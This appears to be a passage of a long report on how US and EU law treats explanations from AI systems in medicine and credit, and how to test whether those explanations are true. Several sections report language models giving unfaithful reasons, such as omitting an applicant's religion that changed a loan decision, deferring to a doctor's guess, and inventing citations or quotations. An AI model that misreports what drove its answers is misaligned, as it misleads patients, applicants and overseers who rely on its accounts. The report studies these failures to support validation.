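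In Xu's invented example, a model recommends the full dose of the blood thinner apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, for a patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information calls for half that dose if a patient meets two of three conditions: being at least 80, weighing no more than 60 kg, or having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three. The model cites guideline wording that doesn't exist, a busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. The doctor could have caught the error by checking the prescribing information. The criterion requires the software to enable a review, which it did, even though nobody carried one out.

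Reading "basis" as medical evidence is more practical, since developers can't generally show at present what caused a language model's answer. It also protects individual patients reasonably well if their doctors have the time and knowledge to check. But it leaves nobody responsible for finding hidden influences on the model's answers. A doctor can't tell from one answer whether the model tends to agree with whatever diagnosis she suggests, and because the product is exempt, its developer doesn't have to show the FDA whether it does.

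### Patients and generative models

The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the January guidance announced nothing new for health chatbots or symptom checkers, and that drafts before 2022 had proposed leniency for some of them. It also says the guidance does not address AI, which is nearly true, since "AI/ML techniques" appears only as an example of a method that developers might describe.

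On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, describes a grid that ranks a function by how far it directs or takes action and by how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive, and software for patients may rank higher because patients can't check what it tells them.

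That last point suggests that independent review can't protect people who ask a chatbot about their own health. The paper proposes testing products instead, on ten elements including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and giving stable answers when a question is reworded. Judging by Innolitics' list, none of the ten covers whether an explanation reports what influenced the answer, though the rewording test could easily be extended by adding a doctor's guess to the question.

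UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, avoids much of the problem. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. On that description, the language model mostly relays what the protocol determines, and anyone with the protocol can check the model's output against it.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. The new paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the FDA was still planning its policy in early November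 2026.

### Europe's high-risk systems

Human review is a reason for exemption under US law, but an extra duty under the European Union's AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024 and covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. A separate list, Annex III, covers credit systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not fraud detection. The scoring model used to refuse the man his $12,000 would be high-risk in Europe. The language model that wrote his letter might not be if it only put the decision into words, even though the letter misled him.

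Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. These duties are owed to the hospital or bank, not to the patient or borrower. (Article 86 separately gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision.)

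Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness offers only modest protection, since wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI.

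The word "interpret" is as ambiguous as "basis". It can mean assessing a model's recommendation or identifying what influenced it. A doctor can often use a recommendation appropriately after checking the medicine, whatever influenced the model. A loan officer is in a weaker position. For example, checking Claude Sonnet 4's stated reasons against the file wouldn't have revealed the influence of an applicant's religion. Oversight of credit decisions therefore requires identifying what influenced the model, but nothing in Article 13 or 14 clearly requires this.

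None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for systems on the Annex III list, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the new dates are largely exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

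Device makers had wanted more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), their trade association, MedTech Europe, complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. The association wanted the AI requirements written into device law so that its members would have one set of rules to follow. The European Commission had proposed something similar in December 2025. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes that proposal as moving device law to a different section of the Act's annex.

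### Who may deny coverage

Rules for health insurers go further than either device regime, because they make a clinician the decision-maker. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may assist, but it can't rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a human clinician to review every denial.

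Such a law assigns responsibility for a denial but does not determine how much thought goes into it. In another of Shiyi Xu's invented cases, a clinic uses a chatbot to assess suicide risk, and its clinicians accept 99% of the "low-risk" results. Although they formally supervise the chatbot, it effectively makes the decisions. An insurer's physician who reads a software summary and signs the draft denial below it is in much the same position.

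A real review would also improve the explanation. If the physician reads the record and denies a scan because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, that is the reason for the denial, regardless of how the software produced its output. If she only signs the letter, it gives the software's stated reason under her name, and a patient who appeals may be arguing against something that played no part in the decision.

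### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation keeps useful tools away from doctors. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, makes this case against the 2022 guidance in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). He warns that one analytical feature could make a hospital's entire record system count as a medical device, so developers leave such features out. He thinks physicians in one trial gained little from GPT-4 partly because they had to consult it separately from the patient's record. He would let record systems add AI tools without review before sale if the tools meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and would use evidence from practice to confirm that they help.

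The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that collects information for a future appointment is much safer than one that tells someone to change a dose today. The Chamber also warns that sharp category lines encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing the risk. That criticism also applies to the existing exemption, because a developer can meet much of the independent-review criterion by adding a fluent rationale with citations, without improving the software's advice.

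Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial because physicians routinely make urgent decisions and the agency cites only one article in support, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. That citation is weak support, but newer experiments with language models provide better evidence for the FDA's concern.

The critics think the exemption asks too much of doctors. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect the January changes to let many generative tools reach clinics without FDA vetting. They argue that explainable output isn't enough. Someone must also find out how much information to give doctors, when to give it and in what form, because doctors can miss a diagnosis if they get too little information or too much. Ranji adds that a generation of clinicians who rely on such tools for routine work may lose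 the skills that a review requires.

Doctors' representatives seem to share this doubt. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups were discussing regulated devices, but their argument raises a problem for the exemption, which depends on the doctor being able to evaluate each recommendation.

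Gottlieb proposes checking tools while they are in use. This is a reasonable way to check patient outcomes, and it would also suit looking for hidden influences on the model's recommendations, which show up only across many cases. Both checks need records of what doctors typed, what the model recommended and what happened to the patient. Goodman and Morgan expect companies to hold much of this data, and researchers would see it only if the companies chose to share it.

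## The legal duty to give reasons for refusing credit

US credit law requires a lender that refuses a loan to tell the applicant which factors counted against the application, so a good argument for refusing isn't enough. Medical device law is less clear, because the "basis" for a recommendation could mean either the evidence for it or whatever caused it.

This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, national origin, age and some other characteristics. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been mainly responsible for it since 2011. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse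 action notice that states the specific reasons or the applicant's right to request them.

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender based the decision on a scoring system, it may cite only factors scored in that system, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. Lenders don't have to give a set number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

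### Applying the rule to the $12,000 loan

The refused man's debts added 4 percentage points to his estimated risk of default, his recent credit applications added 3 and his short time in his job added 2. The table applies the rule to four letters the lender might have sent.

| Reasons in the letter | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our credit standards" | No, it isn't specific |
| "Your income is low for a loan of this size" | No, his income didn't count against him |
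| Debts and length of employment (the actual letter) | Almost certainly not, because it omits the second-largest factor |
| Debts, recent credit applications and length of employment | Yes |

The sentence about income fails as a reason for this refusal because the man's income had nothing to do with it. A language model might write a reason like this if it was given the man's file but not the attributions. The sentence is fluent, his income may indeed be low, and many underwriters would accept low income as a ground for refusal.

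The lender could defend its actual letter by pointing out that it doesn't have to list every factor. But it is hard to see how his employment, at 2 points, could be a principal reason if his credit applications, at 3 points, were not.

The principal reasons can depend on how the lender picks them. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 3 points of added risk from their debts, none from recent credit applications and 1 from employment. The man is worse than them by 1 point on debts, 3 on applications and 1 on employment, so his applications come first under this method, whereas his debts come first when he is compared with all applicants.

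Both methods suit a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. A gradient-boosting model doesn't assign points, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with an attribution method such as SHAP. The CFPB allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but attribution methods can give very different results, as they did in Pratama and Tseng's credit-scoring system. A notice could therefore be inaccurate even if a language model described the attributions perfectly.

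### Reasons that comply but don't help

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The fourth letter in the table is therefore lawful, although it doesn't tell the man how many applications are too many or how long he should wait before applying again.

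Some lenders automatically refuse applicants for certain factors, such as a past bankruptcy, and must then name the factor. If the lender's program stops at the first rule an applicant fails, it never checks the others. A notice that named only that rule would seem to comply, but the applicant could fix that problem and still be refused under another rule.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used an applicant's credit score to disclose up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries was one of them. This list might have alerted the man to his recent applications. However, it explains the credit score and not the lender's decision, so it doesn't replace the reasons that ECOA requires.

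These rules give lenders little legal incentive to have a language model write the notice, because a plain list of factors is enough. Each extra sentence could be wrong, particularly about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, which Zandi and colleagues found to be a weak point of such explanations. The better argument for prose is that applicants may understand it more easily.

### When the language model decides

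Regulation B distinguishes credit scoring systems, which must meet statistical standards, from judgmental systems, which include everything else. A general-purpose chatbot that read a loan file and refused the applicant would probably be a judgmental system. But the CFPB wrote its interpretation for decisions made by people. The reasons for a judgmental refusal must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and there is no such person if the chatbot decides alone. The general requirement that reasons be accurate still applies.

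Many lenders combine the two kinds of system. If a loan officer refuses an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the applicant's score fell in a grey area, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that replaced the officer with a language model would therefore need to know what influenced the model in each case.

A self-explanation can satisfy the duty only if it names the factors that affected the decision. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited the applicant's religion when adding it had changed the loan decision. A lender that copied the model's stated reasons into its notices could in good faith tell a refused applicant that debt was the reason when it was actually religion, which the lender is not allowed to consider.

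### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders using the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms not to tick the nearest item if the true reason wasn't listed.

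Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a law firm's summary, the agency held that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only where it would reduce the compliance burden. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the notice's statement that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final", but the agency's list doesn't show that either circular has been reinstated.

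The duty that the circulars interpreted remains in the regulation despite their withdrawal. The official interpretation still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons and makes no exception for complex models. Lenders and applicants have, however, lost the regulator's plain statement that there is no such exception. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, though a judge may give them little weight.

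### The Earnest settlement

States can also take action against lenders that give inaccurate reasons. In July 2025, two months after the circulars were withdrawn, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest violated ECOA and therefore the state's consumer protection law. Earnest denies the allegations.

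Earnest's staff chose reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that its models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree. According to the allegations, when the real reason was missing, staff selected another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. The model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee with no insight into the scoring model then had to work out why the application had been refused.

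That employee could write down a likely reason but didn't know the real one. A language model that sees an applicant's file and the decision but no attributions is in the same position, and Geng and colleagues found that language models then guess badly.

Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting, and must be able to validate every reason on every notice. This standard would be very hard to meet for a lender that wanted a language model to make its decisions. A lender with a scorecard could meet it by having a program compare each notice with the applicant's points on the scorecard.

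The settlement binds only Earnest and isn't a court ruling. It also covered other allegations, including discrimination, so the $2.5 million wasn't for inaccurate notices alone. There seems to be no public enforcement case yet about reasons that a language model wrote.

### The end of the effects test

The attorney general also accused Earnest of causing disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on the average default rate among their college's former students. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

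For almost 50 years, Regulation B treated disparate impact as a possible violation of ECOA, using what it called the "effects test". CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, removed this test with effect from 21 July. In the agency's view, neutral criteria now violate the Act only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group. The rule also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special lending programmes. It did not amend section 1002.9, so the duty to give accurate reasons is unchanged.

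The agency argues mainly from ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no comparable phrase. Opponents reply that in 2015 the Court also allowed such claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that doesn't refer to effects either. The agency answers that this section includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact claims, and that ECOA has no similar provision. It concedes that the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly.

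Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The agency gives the report little weight because Congress enacted the statute, not the report. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA and two more had assumed they were possible, but the agency considers the courts' analysis thin.

The agency fears that lenders will take race into account to even out their results, and that liability will discourage them from using AI to extend credit to more people. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The agency replies that the law still covers proxies and pretexts. That addresses lenders who choose a proxy on purpose, but not models that learn one from their data without anyone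 intending it.

Courts will make the final decision, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether they will agree with the agency. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge.

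Other federal agencies have taken similar steps, including the Federal Trade Commission, which stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). Mortgage bankers have sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

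### Accurate reasons after the change

Suppose a lender's model refused the man partly because of his ZIP code, which closely tracks race in his city, and nobody had intended this. Under the CFPB's new reading of ECOA, the lender has not discriminated. But if the ZIP code was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must name it in the notice. Omitting it breaks the rule regardless of intent, and the man can complain without proving anything about race.

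Accurate reasons also matter as evidence. An applicant who alleges disparate treatment has to show what the lender considered and why, and has few documents besides the notice. A false reason in the notice may suggest that the lender was hiding the real one. A language model that writes plausible reasons for any refusal would make such evidence less useful, because a false reason might then result from faulty software rather than concealment.

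Accurate reasons now matter less in another way. An applicant who learned that her old college's default rate had counted against her could once have used this to start a disparate-impact claim under ECOA. Now she may have a claim only under state law, unless the loan was for housing. Even then, a single notice could not have shown that a factor harmed one group more than another. That takes data on many applicants, so accurate notices can't replace tests for disparate impact.

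### Europe's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers credit refusals through its rules on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human involvement and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

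A lender can't always avoid these rules by having a person make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs To Be Provided To Data Subjects* explains.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

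The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If trade secrets are at stake, the company must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

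The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible self-explanation is not enough. The equal-weighting account was easy to understand, but it couldn't explain why someone with apparently good credit had been refused, and the Court held that the company had to explain the discrepancy. A language model's explanation of its own decision would have the same problem whenever it left out what had determined that decision.

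The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender can find this out by testing. Suppose it refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 14%, and the refused man's estimate falls from 17% to 13% when a program reruns his file with no recent credit applications. The lender could then tell him that he would have got the loan if he had made no recent applications. This is more useful than anything a US notice must contain. But the lender should rely on the rerun instead of asking a language model what would have changed its decision, since Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models rarely identify the smallest change that would do so.

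CK would still have trouble checking whether an explanation was true. A court-appointed expert in Austria wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could test the company's account. The Court of Justice didn't grant her that list. It left the regulator or court to handle other people's data and trade secrets, and that body may be the only one able to compare the explanation with the system.

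### Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will probably matter little for credit before December 2027, when the rules for high-risk credit systems take effect.

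A language model's explanation of its own assessment can't easily cover the system's role in the decision, because the model has no information about whether a loan officer then studied its advice or approved it unread. The lender has to describe that role itself. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the considerations that support it or the factors that produced it. Under the first reading, a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be enough. The Court's insistence on what a company "actually applied" favours the second reading, but the Court was interpreting a different law.

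The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It requires member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. A lender that refuses such an applicant must tell them about the automated processing and their right to a human assessment.

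An employee could meet the duty to explain by reading the attributions and describing them, or by rerunning the file and reporting what changed. If the employee only asks the language model why it refused the applicant and passes on its answer, nobody has checked whether the explanation is true.

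## Testing a system before anyone relies on its explanations

Validation means collecting evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. A lender that refuses 50,000 applicants a year can't have an employee verify every explanation, so it needs evidence beforehand that nearly all of them will be true. A hospital that gives its doctors a language model needs the same kind of evidence. The right evidence depends on what readers do with the explanations.

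| Readers use the explanation as | The tester checks whether | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the answer | the cited sources exist, support the statements and fit the case | Look up the guideline cited for sending the woman with chest pain home |
| An account of how the system decided | the answer changes as the explanation implies when the facts change | Delete "I think this is reflux" and run her case again |
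| Advice | following it produces the promised result | Rerun the refused man's file with the suggested changes |

### Checking the sources

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Suppose a guideline allows discharge after one normal troponin test only if the pain began more than three hours earlier. If a model cites this guideline for a woman whose pain began two hours ago, the guideline is real and relevant but doesn't cover her.

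Checking that a cited reference exists is the easiest test, and some systems do much better on it than others. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 questions and confirmed none as fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier language models frequently invented or misattributed references when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. OpenEvidence retrieves documents before it writes, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But the OpenEvidence study didn't check whether the references supported the claims.

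*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether cited sources support models' statements. It covers seven models, 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers weren't fully supported.

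Those two figures imply that the unsupported statements cluster. If they were spread at random, five out of six answers with five statements would contain at least one. So a doctor who checks one statement and finds no support for it has reason to doubt the rest of that answer. Newer models may well do better than these, and a hospital can test whether they do.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a practical way to check a model's factual claims against their sources. The model has to quote the passage behind each claim. A program confirms that every claim has a citation and that the quotation appears word for word in the source. A second language model, whose verdicts people have validated, judges whether the quotation is enough to support the claim. The word-for-word check is useful because models sometimes invent quotations, as they did in the experiment on clinical-trial protocols.

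It still takes someone who knows the patient to judge whether the source suits them. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the platform of that name, notes that the platform's answers are often written as if the user practises in the United States, so a Canadian doctor may get accurate citations to the wrong country's guidelines.

### Carrying out the advice

A lender can test an explanation's advice by having a program edit the applicant's file exactly as the explanation proposes and run the decision again. Arunkumar V tested three small models this way, after asking them to tell refused applicants what to change. Between 81% and 86% of their explanations proposed a change that the program could apply, but applying it reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. Most of the explanations failed to address at least one reason for the refusal, and their advice worked in at most 2% of cases. Even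 when an explanation cited facts that could have reversed the decision, the specific changes it proposed worked only about 60% of the time.

A hospital has nothing comparable to rerun for a patient. If the model tells the woman to return when her pain comes back, the hospital can learn whether that was good advice only by following up patients who received it.

### A protocol

Accounts of how a system decided take the most work to test. Most of the following steps also apply to the other two uses, and they should happen in this order:

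1. State the use and the largest error rate that is acceptable.
2. Sample real cases, including rare and borderline ones.
3. Run identical inputs several times to measure random variation.
4. Change facts that the explanation cites and facts that it doesn't, and compare the answers.
5. Look at the results separately for different groups of people.
6. Run the system silently beside current practice.
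7. Run a controlled trial with the intended users, and include wrong outputs.

"Naming the principal reasons for refusing personal loans of up to $25,000" is a specific enough use to test, while "explaining loan refusals" is too broad. For the specific use, the lender might accept silent reversals in at most 0.1% of refusals. A silent reversal occurs when changing a fact the explanation doesn't mention reverses the decision.

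McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise researchers to set such thresholds before they see any results. They also warn that overall accuracy can mislead. If 5% of patient notes record a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. A hospital therefore needs a separate limit for missed heart attacks. It will have to make its own case for that limit, since McKinney and colleagues concede that there are still no settled thresholds for many measures.

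### Choosing the cases

Exam scores can overstate how well a model diagnoses patients. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, turned 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain into a test in which the model starts with the patient's history, requests examinations and then gives a diagnosis in its own words. The best system was right about half the time, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment, depending on the model. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another language model graded the answers, using a rubric that physicians had calibrated. Still, leading models score far higher on the exam questions in MedQA.

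McKinney and colleagues recommend testing on consecutive cases, which stops the tester from picking clear-cut ones. They also recommend giving the model only the information the doctor had at the time. For the woman with chest pain, that excludes any note written after a second troponin test.

However, consecutive cases include few rare ones. If 5% of chest-pain patients are having a heart attack, 300 consecutive patients include about 15 heart attacks, too few to learn much about how the model handles them. The tester should add more of the rare cases and report them separately, because mixing them in would distort the overall error rate.

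Borderline cases also matter because they can reveal influences too small to change clear decisions. If the lender refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 14%, an influence of half a percentage point can change the decision for a man at 14.2% but not for a man at 17%, so a test that used only clear refusals would miss it.

The cases should also come from the place where people will use the system. Physicians who reviewed a language model's advice in Kenyan clinics found two errors that an American test set would not have revealed. The model had read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It had also flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

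### Repeating and changing the inputs

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. Bolla and colleagues ran each exam question ten times, and the share of runs that gave the same answer ranged from 73% for OpenBioLLM-8B to 96% for MedGemma-27B. McKinney and colleagues suggest lowering the randomness setting and starting a fresh session for every case, so that earlier cases can't affect later ones. Starting a fresh session is good advice, but lowering the randomness is right only if the finished product will use the same setting. Otherwise, the tester measures a more consistent system than the one doctors will get.

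Changing only the obvious facts, such as sex, race and age, isn't enough to test a model's explanations. Mayne and colleagues studied which changes went with highly misleading explanations, meaning those that led every observer to predict the model's next answer wrongly. On the income task, such explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the person's education changed and 1.25 times as likely when the occupation changed. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference. A tester who varied only those three would have overestimated how reliable the explanations were.

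The tester should also change facts in the input, not the conclusions a model drew from them. In a worked example about a newborn from Bolla and colleagues, the model cited five concepts for its answer. Two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, don't appear among the facts of the case as printed. The answer changed when the researchers "removed" each one, and their scoring counted both as genuine causes. The removal may have deleted part of an answer option, or the answer may have changed by chance.

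A lender that uses a language model only to put a scoring model's attributions into a letter has to test whether the attributions match what happens when a program reruns the scoring model with different inputs, and whether the letter matches the attributions. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, which grew out of discussions with US banks, covers the first test. It describes banks validating an explanation technique in the specific context where they apply it, instead of assuming that a well-known method will work.

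### How many tests are enough

Suppose the lender samples 300 refused applicants. When a program changes a fact that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the ZIP code, and runs each file again, the system still refuses all 300.

If the true rate of silent reversals is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that still fits the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

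$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

If 300 tests produce no reversals, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as about 1%. Among 50,000 refusals, that would be 500 people whose letters left out a fact that decided the outcome. A single reversal in the 300 tests raises this upper limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1%, or 50 people, takes about 3,000 tests without a reversal. If the true rate were 0.2%, or 100 people a year, 300 tests would miss the problem more than half the time.

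The tests have to be independent, so the lender needs 300 different applicants, drawn at random from the refusals it cares about, rather than ten changes to each of 30 applicants. The limit also applies only to whichever fact the program altered, so finding no problem with ZIP codes is no evidence about names.

Each group needs its own sample. If 30 of the 300 applicants were over 65 and none of their decisions were reversed, the upper limit on the reversal rate for older applicants is about 10%. McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing the groups in advance, typically by age, sex, race and ethnicity. If the lender checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect one false alarm even when nothing is wrong, so it has to correct for the number of comparisons.

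All this applies only to a system that gives the same answer every time it is given the same file, as a scoring model does. A language model that reversed 3% of its decisions when nothing had changed would have about one chance in 10,000 of completing 300 tests without a reversal.

In that case the lender has to compare how often decisions reverse when a file changes with how often they reverse when it stays the same. Say it takes 1,000 applicants, some approved and some refused, and has the language model decide each file twice. Thirty decisions (3%) reverse. It then changes only the applicants' names and runs the model again, and 40 decisions (4%) reverse. The lender can't attribute all 40 to the names, because about 30 reversals would have happened anyway, and the other 10 could be chance too. If we treat the two sets of runs as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference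 is about −0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The lender would need roughly 5,300 applicants in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3% and 4%.

The direction of the reversals can settle the matter sooner. Two runs of an unchanged file are interchangeable, so chance turns approvals into refusals about as often as it does the opposite. If the new names cost 20 applicants their loans and won loans for another 20, the names may have had no effect. If 32 lost a loan and 8 gained one, chance is a very poor explanation, even though the reversal rate is 4% both times. (This is why the sample has to include approved applicants. Refused ones can only reverse in one direction.)

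The 3% is a problem in itself. If it holds among refusals, about 1,500 of the 50,000 refused applicants would have got the loan had the lender run their files again. Chance decided their cases, but their refusal letters won't list it as a principal reason.

### Running silently

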